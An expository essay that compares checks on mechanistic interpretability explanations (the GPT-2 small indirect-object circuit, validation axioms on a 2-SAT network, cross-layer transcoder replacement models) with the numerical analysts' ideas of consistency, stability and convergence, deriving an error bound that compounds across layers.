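# Certifying that an explanation of a neural network converges to its true mechanism

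## Circuits, faithfulness tests and the numerical idea of convergence

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts a network's numerical parameters until its outputs are good enough. No programmer writes the procedure the network follows, so researchers have to look inside the trained network to find it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into components, propose what each one does, and test the proposals. By the paper's definition, people understand a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

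An explanation here is a description precise enough to run or test. The usual test runs it alongside the network on a sample of inputs and compares the results. Even if the two agree on every input tried, more is needed to call the explanation the network's mechanism, meaning the causal steps inside the network that produce the behaviour. Numerical analysts faced a similar question when computing approximate solutions of differential equations. By 1956 they knew precisely what was needed for one large class of problems, and it was more than good agreement at each step.

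### A circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is an early language model from OpenAI, tiny by present standards. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable token. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each of these components adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs on a given input.

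In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how this model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

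That last figure compares two names and ignores every other word in the vocabulary. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same model and task, reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the expected next token. Wang and colleagues therefore explain the logit difference, which is narrower than explaining how GPT-2 small does the task.

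Their explanation is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim is responsible for the behaviour. It contains 26 attention heads and works by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first and signal the repetition. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary". Two further groups detect the repetition by another route, and one group makes the right answer less likely, perhaps to guard against confident mistakes. The seventh group, the backup heads, comes up below.

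Wang and colleagues found these heads by intervening on the network and measuring how the logit difference changed. Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value. The simplest choice is zero, but zero is arbitrary, later components may rely on the usual average, and the researchers found the results noisy. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names. This preserves information about the sentence's grammar while removing information about which name is repeated.

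Patching replaces an activation with the one from a particular other input, rather than with an average. Wang and colleagues introduced a variant called path patching, in which the replacement reaches only chosen later components, without passing through other attention heads. This separates a head's direct effect from effects that other heads pass on. Working backwards from the logits, Wang and colleagues found the heads that act on them directly, then looked for the heads that act on those heads, and so on.

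Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the network under a stated test. Here the test ablates every attention head outside the circuit and measures the average logit difference again. If $F(M)$ is the average in the full model and $F(C)$ is the average in the circuit, the gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$ was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's 3.56. The test left the MLPs intact. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer destroys the model's ability to do the task, so the 87% depends on MLPs that the circuit doesn't explain as well as on its 26 heads.

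When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though on their account this should have ruined the model's answer. Other heads, which normally do not move the right name to the output, took over the job, and the researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the network at random and so encourages redundancy, but they did not establish this.

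Redundancy of this kind defeats the faithfulness test. Imagine a network that contains two identical sub-circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. An explanation that names only one of them reproduces every output, and it is still half of the story. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test: remove the same set of heads $R$ from the circuit and from the model, and ask whether the two still agree, that is, whether

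$$|F(C\setminus R)-F(M\setminus R)|$$

stays small for every $R$ inside the circuit. They compared their circuit with a cruder one that leaves out the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer. On faithfulness the crude circuit did better, with a gap of 0.1 against 0.46. On completeness it failed quickly.

The full circuit's completeness result depends on how $R$ is chosen, because there are too many subsets to test them all. When the researchers drew sets at random, or removed one whole class of heads at a time, the gaps were small and the circuit looked complete. When they built $R$ head by head to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The crude circuit did about as badly under that search. The full circuit did better on a third test, minimality, which checks whether every head contributes. Each head accounts for at least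 1% of the logit difference under some choice of other heads to remove.

The circuit also supported a correct prediction about new inputs. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a passage that repeats both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues wrote such passages, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. In a control that added another mention of the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also concede that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second mention of the indirect object as well on such passages, which their account does not cover.

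### Consistency, stability and convergence

A differential equation states how a quantity changes from moment to moment. The advection equation is among the simplest:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=-v\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}.$$

The advection equation describes a substance, such as a dye, carried by a steady flow at speed $v$. Its exact solution is the initial shape moved to the right, unchanged. Most equations have no such simple solution, so a computer approximates one in finite steps. It stores values at grid points a distance $\Delta x$ apart and applies a rule, called the scheme, that uses the values at one time to approximate those a time $\Delta t$ later. The computed values are meant to approach the true ones as both $\Delta x$ and $\Delta t$ shrink.

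Whether there is a true solution to approach is a question about the equation, and it comes first. In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for what is now the standard notion of a well-posed problem, and *Well-Posed Problems* (2019), a set of lecture notes, gives them in the usual textbook form:

1. a solution exists;
2. the solution is unique;
3. it depends continuously on the data, so that a small change in the starting values makes only a small change in the result.

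Deducing an earlier temperature distribution from a later one violates the third condition: tiny differences in the final temperatures correspond to enormous differences in the past. Refining the grid does not cure that, since the fault lies in the question. (Uniqueness is no formality for circuits either, where several may fit the same evidence.)

The scheme's local truncation error is the difference between the exact solution at the next time and the result of taking one step from the exact solution at the current time. *Accuracy, Stability, and Convergence* (Trefethen, 1994) says that a scheme has order of accuracy $p$ if this error shrinks at least as fast as $(\Delta t)^{p+1}$, and that it is consistent if $p$ is greater than zero. The exponent is $p+1$ rather than $p$ because covering a fixed time $T$ takes $T/\Delta t$ steps, so one-step errors of size $(\Delta t)^{p+1}$ add up to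 something of size $(\Delta t)^p$, provided that nothing amplifies them along the way. Some definitions divide the one-step error by $\Delta t$, which lowers the exponent to $p$ without changing the order of accuracy.

The word "consistency" can mislead readers from other fields. In numerical analysis, it concerns the error a scheme makes in a single step from the correct starting point, not what happens to that error in later steps. Statisticians call an estimator consistent when it approaches the true value as the sample grows, which is much closer to what numerical analysts call convergence. Some papers on circuits use the word in still other ways.

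Let $S$ be one step of a numerical scheme, so $S^n$ is $n$ steps. The scheme is stable if some constant $K$, the same for all small step sizes $\Delta t$, limits how much $S^n$ can enlarge any starting state within the time span $T$: $\|S^n\|\le K$ whenever $n\Delta t\le T$. This definition does not involve the differential equation, so an analyst can prove that a scheme is stable without knowing which equation it is supposed to solve, let alone the solution.

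The goal is for the scheme to converge, meaning that for every starting state and every time up to $T$, the computed solution approaches the exact one as $\Delta t$ goes to zero.

In *Survey of the Stability of Linear Finite Difference Equations*, Lax and Richtmyer (1956) proved that a consistent linear scheme for a well-posed linear initial-value problem converges if and only if it is stable. This result is now called the Lax equivalence theorem.

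The more useful half of the proof is short. Let $E$ be the exact evolution over one time step and $u_0$ the starting state. Then

$$S^n u_0-E^n u_0=\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}S^{\,n-1-j}\,(S-E)\,E^{\,j}u_0 .$$

Each term, read from right to left, applies the exact solution for $j$ steps, then the local error of one step, then the scheme for the remaining steps. Consistency makes each local error smaller than $\varepsilon\Delta t$, for any $\varepsilon>0$, once the step is small enough. Stability ensures that the remaining steps enlarge it by at most a factor of $K$. There are $n$ terms and $n\Delta t\le T$, so the total error is at most $K\varepsilon T$, which can be made as small as one likes. To show that convergence implies stability, Lax and Richtmyer use a general theorem about families of linear operators. If the computed results stay bounded for each starting state separately, as convergence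 requires, then a single bound holds for all starting states at once.

In practice, an analyst can use a Taylor expansion to check consistency and can check stability from the scheme alone, so neither check requires the true solution, which is normally unknown. Trefethen notes that consistency, stability and convergence must all refer to the same measure of error.

### A scheme that is nearly right at every step

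The advection equation has an obvious scheme that is consistent and useless. It steps forward in time and estimates the slope at each grid point from the two neighbours on either side, which gives it the name forward-time, centred-space:

$$u_i^{\,n+1}=u_i^{\,n}-\frac{c}{2}\left(u_{i+1}^{\,n}-u_{i-1}^{\,n}\right),\qquad c=\frac{v\,\Delta t}{\Delta x}.$$

Here $i$ numbers the grid points, $n$ numbers the time steps, and the Courant number $c$ is the fraction of a grid cell that the flow crosses in one step. With $c$ held fixed, the scheme is first-order accurate, so halving both the grid spacing and the time step reduces the one-step error to about a quarter.

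To see what becomes of the errors, break the grid values into waves of different lengths. Because the scheme is linear it acts on each wave separately and multiplies it by a fixed factor at every step. Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The 1-d advection equation*, derives this factor, $A=1-\mathrm{i}\,c\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle through which the wave turns from one grid point to the next. Its size is given by

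$$|A|^2=1+c^2\sin^2\theta .$$

The true solution only shifts waves along, so the correct size is exactly 1. The scheme's factor is larger than 1 for almost every wave, and largest for waves four grid cells long, where $\sin\theta=1$. At a Courant number of 0.5, the square of the factor for these waves is 1.25, so the factor is about 1.118. The waves therefore grow by about 12% per step, and by a factor of about 70,000 over 100 steps.

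Halving both spacings doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same moment, so the growth factor rises from 70,000 to 70,000 squared, or nearly five billion. The one-step error shrinks only fourfold, so refinement makes the overall error larger.

A short test could still miss the problem. If the initial pulse is very smooth, the four-cell wave enters only through the computer's rounding errors, which have a relative size of about $10^{-16}$. After 50 steps the wave is on the order of $10^{-14}$, far too small to see. After 400 steps it exceeds 2,000 and hides the pulse. Lax and Richtmyer allow that an unstable scheme can converge for special starting data, but the data would have to be chosen "with diabolical care" to contain none of the waves that grow. Their definition therefore requires convergence for every starting state.

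The repair is a small one. The upwind scheme takes the slope from the side the flow comes from:

$$u_i^{\,n+1}=u_i^{\,n}-c\left(u_i^{\,n}-u_{i-1}^{\,n}\right).$$

Trefethen lists the upwind scheme as first-order accurate, like the centred scheme. The course notes *Numerical Partial Differential Equation II* derive its amplification factor, $1-c(1-e^{-\mathrm{i}\theta})$, whose magnitude never exceeds 1 as long as $c$ is at most 1. At $c=0.5$, a wave four cells long shrinks by a factor of 0.707 per step, so after 100 steps it is about $10^{-15}$ of its original size. Because the scheme is consistent, and stable when $c$ is at most 1, it converges under that condition by the Lax equivalence theorem.

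The upwind answer can still be poor on any particular grid, because the scheme also damps waves that belong in the solution. At $c=0.5$, a wave 40 cells long loses about 27% of its height in 100 steps. If the grid spacing and time step are both halved, the same wave spans 80 cells, the computation takes 200 steps, and the loss is about 14%. The error roughly halves when the spacings do, which is first-order convergence.

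An example of Trefethen's shows even more clearly how little we can tell about stability from the one-step error. He ran another scheme, leap frog, on the same kind of equation, with the ratio of time step to grid spacing set to 0.9 in the first run and 1.1 in the second. The errors made at each step were about the same size in both runs, but the wave travelled correctly in the first and was destroyed by a sawtooth oscillation in the second.

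In 1928 Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy observed that a scheme cannot converge for all starting data if it ignores data on which the true solution depends. This gives a quick check that catches some unstable schemes. At a ratio of 1.1, information in the leap frog scheme travels more slowly than the wave, so that run had to fail. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the centred scheme at Courant number 0.5 satisfies it and is still unstable.

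### How far the theorem reaches

Whether a scheme is stable depends on how the grid is refined. The centred scheme is unstable whenever $\Delta t$ shrinks in proportion to $\Delta x$. Trefethen shows that it becomes stable if $\Delta t$ shrinks in proportion to $(\Delta x)^2$, but nobody uses it that way because the time steps have to be so small.

The restriction to linear problems matters more. Trefethen writes that Lax and Richtmyer's theory for partial differential equations does not handle nonlinear problems, and *Lax Equivalence Theorem*, an appendix to a set of course notes, calls the available results for nonlinear problems limited. For ordinary differential equations, which involve no spatial grid, a similar equivalence theorem by Germund Dahlquist does cover nonlinear problems.

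Ardourel and Jebeile (2021), in *Numerical instability and dynamical systems*, argue that the textbook criteria for stability do not suffice in practice. One of their examples is an early model of the atmosphere whose computation broke down after about 56 simulated days, and reducing the time step could not prevent this. Another is a simple pendulum. Its exact motion repeats forever, but a standard method that passes the usual stability tests makes the computed motion spiral slowly inwards as small errors accumulate at each step.

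The pendulum example is consistent with the equivalence theorems, which describe what happens over a fixed time span as the step shrinks. Ardourel and Jebeile instead fix the step and ask whether the computed motion ever strays from the true one. Both requirements are reasonable, and a scheme can meet the first without meeting the second. The atmosphere model is the more serious case because its nonlinear terms keep producing waves too short for any grid to represent. A neural network is also nonlinear, so a bound on how errors pass from one layer to the next needs its own argument.

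## How errors in an explanation build up from layer to layer

The argument behind Lax and Richtmyer's theorem applies to neural networks with little change. It requires only a limit on how much each step of the explanation can magnify a difference in its input, so the steps don't have to be linear.

The network computes its output in $L$ steps, $x_i=f_i(x_{i-1})$, where $x_0$ is the input, $x_L$ is the output and the values in between are activations. For GPT-2 small, the steps could be the 12 layers. The explanation also has $L$ steps, $z_i=g_i(z_{i-1})$, which act on its own variables. It may have a single variable for the name that occurs twice, where the network has a long list of activations. An alignment map $\alpha_i$ translates the activations after step $i$ into the explanation's variables. The explanation starts from the translated input, $z_0=\alpha_0(x_0)$, and uses nothing else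 from the network.

The local error of step $i$ is the error it makes when it starts from the network's own activations:

$$e_i=\lVert g_i(\alpha_{i-1}(x_{i-1}))-\alpha_i(x_i)\rVert .$$

The accumulated error, $E_i=\lVert z_i-\alpha_i(x_i)\rVert$, compares the network with an explanation that has been running on its own results since the start. To connect the two, let $K_i$ be the Lipschitz constant of $g_i$, the smallest number for which $\lVert g_i(z)-g_i(z')\rVert\le K_i\lVert z-z'\rVert$ whatever $z$ and $z'$ are. Step $i$ can magnify the error it inherits by at most $K_i$, and it adds its own local error, so

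$$E_i\le K_iE_{i-1}+e_i .$$

The explanation starts with no error. Applying the inequality $L$ times therefore gives

$$E_L\le\sum_{i=1}^{L}e_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{L}K_j .$$

Each local error contributes its full size, multiplied by the constants of all later steps. This result applies elementary mathematics to explanations. It is not a published interpretability theorem, although a version for discrete variables, discussed below, has been published.

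If an explanation has 12 steps, each with a local error of 0.01, and every constant is 1, the final error is at most 0.12. If every constant is 1.5, the bound rises to about 2.57, with the first step contributing 0.86 and the last only 0.01. If every constant is 0.5, the bound falls to 0.02, because each step shrinks the error passed to it. When the constants exceed 1, an analyst who allows the same error at every layer is therefore far too lenient with the early layers.

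The Lipschitz constants are properties of the explanation, so an analyst can compute them without the network. But the bound can overstate the real error, because each constant describes the worst pair of inputs, and real errors may cancel or fall in directions that don't affect later steps. The local errors do depend on the network. If researchers know them only for a sample of inputs, the bound covers only that sample.

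A small bound also shows closeness only under the chosen alignment maps. If each $\alpha_i$ runs the rest of the network and outputs the final answer, then every step of the explanation just copies that answer, and both the local errors and the bound are zero. The explanation doesn't describe how the network computes the answer, because the maps do all the computation. A test that permits very flexible alignment maps therefore gives little evidence that an explanation is correct.

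### What could shrink in place of the time step

A numerical analyst can halve the time step to get a more accurate answer, but a trained network has a fixed number of layers, so stability means something different for it. A single step of a stable scheme may enlarge differences by a factor such as $1+C\Delta t$, because over $T/\Delta t$ steps these factors multiply to at most $e^{CT}$, however small $\Delta t$ becomes. With a fixed number of layers, the product is finite whenever each layer enlarges differences by a finite factor, so stability is a matter of degree.

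Convergence requires a sequence of explanations whose local errors go to zero. The products of the constants must also stay bounded along that sequence, which is not guaranteed, because a more detailed explanation could easily have more sensitive steps.

The number of samples is the most obvious quantity to use for defining convergence, but it is the least suitable, because more samples make the measurement of an error more precise without making the error smaller. If a step in the explanation is wrong on 18% of inputs, testing it on a million samples will give a precise estimate of that error rate but leave the explanation just as inaccurate.

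Increasing the explanation's size is more promising. A larger explanation can include more heads or features, which can reduce its local errors. As it grows, however, it approaches the network itself, with the identity as every alignment map, and at that limit it has zero error but explains nothing. An analyst solving a differential equation wants the exact solution and doesn't have it, whereas researchers already have an exact copy of the network. They therefore have to stop short of the limit, and what matters is how fast the error falls as the explanation grows.

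*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures models and explanations by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. It proves a "complexity gap" theorem: if an explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two give different outputs on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model's function, so the model's complexity could not exceed the explanation's by more than that constant.

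The theorem is correct but weaker than it sounds. It guarantees only that the explanation and the network disagree on at least one input, which may never occur in practice. Rao derives a lower bound on the worst-case error from it, but that bound is the smallest distance between a right output and any wrong one, which is zero when outputs vary continuously. The complexity in the theorem is that of the function the network computes, not of its weights. If a network with a billion parameters only adds two numbers, an explanation a billionth of its size could match it on every input. The theorem also does not address mechanism, because it treats an explanation only as a function from inputs to outputs.

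*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that a much simpler approximation can lose almost no accuracy. The construction starts from a simple probability distribution over outputs and slightly changes the probabilities of two outputs that only an enormous program could describe. Comparing the two distributions reveals which outputs changed, so the altered distribution must be about as complex as those outputs. Its complexity can be arbitrarily large while the simple distribution remains an almost perfect approximation.

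The last candidate is the fineness with which an explanation divides up the inputs, and here there is a proved rate of convergence. Suppose the model takes $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and returns one number, with Lipschitz constant $K$. Rao cuts the space of inputs into $m^d$ small cubes and uses the model's value at the centre of each cube as the answer for the whole cube. The error is at most

$$\frac{K\sqrt d}{2m},$$

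so doubling $m$ halves the bound, as in a first-order numerical scheme. The number of cubes is the trouble. For $K=1$ and a guaranteed error of 0.01, two inputs require 71 cubes per side, or 5,041 in all. Ten inputs require 159 per side, which comes to about $10^{22}$.

Even with unlimited storage, this sequence converges to a table of the model's answers, which doesn't explain how the network computes them. A partition would be more useful if each cell held a short description of the steps the network takes there. But the local errors of those steps would then have to shrink as the cells did, and the theorem doesn't show that they would.

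### Right and wrong in place of near and far

Lipschitz constants suit quantities that vary continuously, but many explanations use discrete variables, such as a name, a clause, or true and false. To get a discrete value from activations, an alignment map has to set a threshold, for example by counting a neuron as "on" above 0.5. An arbitrarily small change in activation across that threshold flips the value, so no finite Lipschitz constant can bound the map there.

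A discrete step erases some small errors and turns others into complete mistakes, depending on the margin, which is the distance from the activation to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, an activation of 0.7 with an error of 0.1 still counts as on, and the next step receives exactly the right input. An activation of 0.55 with the same error may count as off.

The same reasoning applies when a language model picks its top token. If every logit in the explanation is within 0.12 of the network's, the difference between two logits is off by at most 0.24, so a token that leads all others by more than that remains the top token. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the right name led the wrong one by 3.56 on average, well above 0.24. Errors of 2.57 per logit, as in the calculation with constants of 1.5, could change the difference by up to 5.14 and reverse that lead.

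Because margins vary from input to input, the natural measure of error for a discrete step is how often it gives the wrong value. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) base four axioms on this measure in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, drawing on abstract interpretation, a method for analysing programs through simplified versions of them. They split the network and the explanation into the same number of components, and translate activations into the explanation's variables, as above, and back again. Each axiom requires agreement on at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs, at every step.

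| Axiom | What has to agree | Steps under test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | The explanation's variables after running from the input to step $i$, and the network's translated activations there | Composed |
| 2. Component equivalence | The same, but step $i$ starts from the network's own translated activations | Single |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | The network's final output before and after the explanation takes over its first $i$ steps | Composed |
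| 4. Component replaceability | The network's final output before and after the explanation takes over step $i$ alone | Single |

Two further axioms require that a compiler could turn the explanation back into a network of the same form. Palumbo and colleagues leave these for future work.

Axiom 2 is the discrete form of small local error, and Axiom 1 of small accumulated error. Palumbo and colleagues also prove how the two are linked. The explanation is right after a given step if it was right after the previous one and the new step makes no local mistake. So if each step fails on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the explanation is wrong after $i$ steps on at most $i\varepsilon$ of them. This is the telescoping bound with every constant equal to 1, and it gives the same figure of at most 12% of inputs wrong after 12 steps that each fail on 1%. With 100 such steps, the bound reaches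 100% and is useless.

The proof of a similar bound for the two replaceability axioms assumes that every component of the network is invertible and that the translation back exactly undoes the translation forward. The paper recommends testing the composed steps directly instead of inferring their result from tests of the individual steps.

### A small network that checks formulas

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of the form "this or that", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network answered 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

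Their explanation has three steps. The first layer parses the formula into clauses and stores each clause at the position of its second variable. In the second layer, 34 MLP neurons check the formula against various assignments of true and false to its five variables. There are 32 possible assignments. The output step is a logical OR, which labels the formula satisfiable if any of these neurons is on. The researchers inferred the parsing step from the attention patterns. The neurons were harder to interpret, so the researchers fitted a small decision tree to each one, using the formula's satisfying assignments to predict whether the neuron would be on.

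They then ran the tests twice, first on their original explanation and then on a deliberately corrupted version, whose parsing step had a 1% chance of replacing each clause with a random one. With ten clauses per formula, this affects nearly one formula in ten. The table gives the error rates in percent for the original version and then the corrupted one. Each figure is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so a perfect match on the test formulas appears as 0.004.

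| Axiom | Parsing | Checking | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | 0.004 → 9.6 | 18.2 → 21.2 | 1.3 → 3.2 |
| 2. Component equivalence | 0.004 → 9.4 | 18.2 → 18.2 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | 4.2 → 5.8 | 1.3 → 3.1 | 1.3 → 3.2 |
| 4. Component replaceability | 4.2 → 5.8 | 1.3 → 1.3 | 0.4 → 0.4 |

The sabotage has no effect on the single-step tests of the later components, because those tests give each component correct input. In the composed tests, it more than doubles the error in the final answer.

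In the unsabotaged case, the three local error rates add up to a worst-case bound of about 18.6% on the final error. The measured error is 1.3%, so the bound is valid but about 14 times too high. Most mistakes about individual neurons don't change the OR's output, which is the same whether one neuron is on or three are.

Palumbo and colleagues also tried a simpler account of the neurons, in which each neuron turns on if at least one assignment on a fixed list satisfies the formula. This account gets the neurons wrong on 30.9% of formulas, compared with 18.2% for the decision trees. But its final answer differs from the network's on only 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the trees, so a researcher who looked only at outputs would have picked the account that describes the neurons less accurately.

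The good replaceability figures for the checking step depend on a choice in the translation back to activations. A neuron counts as on above 0.5, but the translation sets it to 2 if it is on in the explanation. Without this larger value, the network's answer changes on 24.9% of formulas. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that the real network may sometimes need several neurons to be moderately active at once, whereas their explanation uses a plain OR. If so, the larger value hides a difference between the explanation and the network's mechanism.

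The definition of agreement matters as much. The parsing step matches perfectly if "$a$ or $b$" and "$b$ or $a$" count as the same clause, but fails on 84.9% of formulas if they don't. Ignoring the order is reasonable here, since the clauses mean the same thing and the order barely affects the second layer. The choice is harder to defend in Palumbo and colleagues' other study, of a network that adds numbers modulo 113, for which Neel Nanda and colleagues had published an explanation in 2023. The middle step of that explanation produces continuous values. When Palumbo and colleagues rounded these to one decimal place, the explanation and the network essentially never agreed. When they instead counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything downstream, the match was perfect. They acknowledge that the second rule weakens the test of the network's internal behaviour. It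 weakens the test considerably, because it defines internal agreement by its effect on the output.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives at each layer closely match the model's own. In the notation above, behavioural faithfulness requires a small $E_L$, and explanatory faithfulness requires a small $E_i$ at every layer. The decision trees are more explanatorily faithful than the simpler account of the 2-SAT neurons, even though their final answers are worse.

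The definition doesn't specify a threshold or an alignment map, so anyone who applies it has to choose both, and the modular addition network shows how much the result can depend on those choices. The definition also compares activations only on inputs from the distribution. A network and an explanation could match at every layer on those inputs and still respond differently when someone changes an activation by hand.

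### Replacement models

Hand-built explanations like the one for 2-SAT don't scale to the language models people use. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic approach from Anthropic that replaces the network's MLPs with more readable units. Because these units are numerous, trained, and arranged in layers, they are also useful for studying how errors accumulate.

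The units are features, each active on few tokens and often recognisable as a concept, such as "Texas" or "say a word that starts with D". Together they form a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both reconstruction error and having many features active at once. In an 18-layer research model, a transcoder with 10 million features had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. In the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token.

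These errors are local because the features take the original model's activations as input. In the full replacement model, the features replace every MLP while attention runs as usual, so each layer receives activations already altered by earlier replacements. The features were not trained on such inputs. For the 18-layer model, the full replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts.

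Ameisen and colleagues measured that figure only on prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial continuations. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. They also point out that the test is harsh, because one error anywhere along the way can spoil the result. Agreement improved as the transcoder grew. One cannot combine the 11.5% and the 50% into an estimate of the constants $K_i$, because the first measures distance between activations and the second counts changed answers.

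To study a particular prompt, they use a corrected version, the local replacement model. It adds to each reconstruction $\hat y$ an error term equal to whatever the reconstruction missed:

$$\hat y+(y-\hat y)=y .$$

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes the local replacement model as preserving the original MLP outputs by adjusting the reconstructions. The local replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns and normalisation denominators. Every activation and logit then matches the original exactly on the one prompt the replacement was built for.

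The match follows from the arithmetic and would hold for any features. Even a transcoder with no features would match exactly, because the error terms would supply the entire output of every MLP. In terms of the telescoping bound, the correction resets the accumulated error to zero at each layer, so there is no accumulated error left to test. Ameisen and colleagues say that the match does not guarantee a shared mechanism, and they compare it to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can differ from it everywhere else.

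The error terms are useful for showing how much the features fail to explain. Ameisen and colleagues draw graphs of the steps behind an output, in which error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own. One score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back through features to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes. For one example prompt, the score was 0.61, compared with 0.37 when each layer had a separate transcoder whose features wrote only to that layer. When another prompt used scrambled letters to disguise a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the features related to the refusal came from.

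Copied attention patterns leave a gap in the explanation that is harder to see. In one example, the model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing the option with 1945. The graph traced the answer to features that respond to the correct option, but it didn't show how the model recognised that option as correct. This is because that computation determines the attention patterns, which are fixed in the local replacement model.

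### Errors after a disturbance

The corrected model agrees with the original by construction, so comparing the two is informative only when researchers disturb both. Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features in the original model and checked whether the features downstream changed as the graph predicts. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. They add that the immediate effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to match the prediction, given how they intervene with attention held fixed, so the real test is the effect two or more links down the chain.

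They also made matching disturbances in the local replacement model and the original and tracked the effects through the layers. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded in later layers, where the replacement model's response gradually drifted from the original's in direction and could be badly wrong in size. The telescoping bound allows for this build-up. Researchers could measure it only because the error terms stay fixed at their values for the undisturbed prompt and so no longer correct for it.

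Cross-layer features can also improve the error bound while making the explanation worse. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder compressed this chain into features at the first layer that write directly to later ones. The resulting graph is shorter, so it has fewer links at which an error could grow. But if the original model passes the signal from layer to layer, the shorter graph describes a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues themselves count such cases as unfaithful.

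Larger transcoders in the 18-layer model had smaller reconstruction errors, so they were better approximations by the local measure, but their errors in the size of the response to a disturbance compounded worse. This is the most worrying result for the numerical analogy, because the centred scheme for the advection equation also fails through faster error growth when the grid is refined, even though the error per step shrinks. The resemblance may be superficial, though. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the problem, because the original model rescales its activations at every layer and the local replacement model cannot do the same. If so, the growth comes from how they built the replacement model, and larger transcoders might work well once the rescaling is restored.

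## What agreement on sampled inputs shows

Researchers seldom measure errors at every layer. More often they compare the explanation's outputs with the network's on a sample of inputs. This comparison measures only the accumulated error $E_L$, not the local errors that produce it, so it doesn't check consistency in the numerical sense.

Local errors can cancel before they reach the output. Suppose a network adds 1 to its input and then adds 2, while the explanation adds 2 and then adds 1. The outputs agree on every possible input, so testing outputs won't reveal the mistake, however large the sample. Yet each step of the explanation is off by 1 when it starts from the network's own values, and comparing the intermediate values would reveal this. A milder version occurred with Palumbo and colleagues' 2-SAT network, where one explanation predicted the neurons less accurately than another but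 predicted the answer more accurately.

Unlike checking single steps, comparing outputs tests the whole chain of steps, so it will usually reveal an error that grew along the way, at least on the inputs tested.

Errors can cancel in a second way in Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score, because it compares two averages. If a circuit's logit difference were 2 higher than the full network's on half the sentences and 2 lower on the other half, the averages would be equal. Counting the inputs on which the explanation and the network disagree avoids this problem and allows a simple statistical guarantee.

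### What a perfect score guarantees

Let $q$ be the probability that the explanation and the network disagree on an input drawn at random from the test distribution. The chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent tests is

$$(1-q)^n\le e^{-qn}.$$

If $q$ were $3/n$ or more, this chance would be at most $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. So after $n$ tests without a disagreement, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about $3/n$. For 10,000 tests, that is 0.03%. Palumbo and colleagues' figure of 0.004% for a perfect match is the same kind of bound.

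Such a bound is strong enough for most scientific purposes, but it does not rule out rare failures. A rate of 0.03% still allows 300 disagreements in a million uses, and lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a disagreement.

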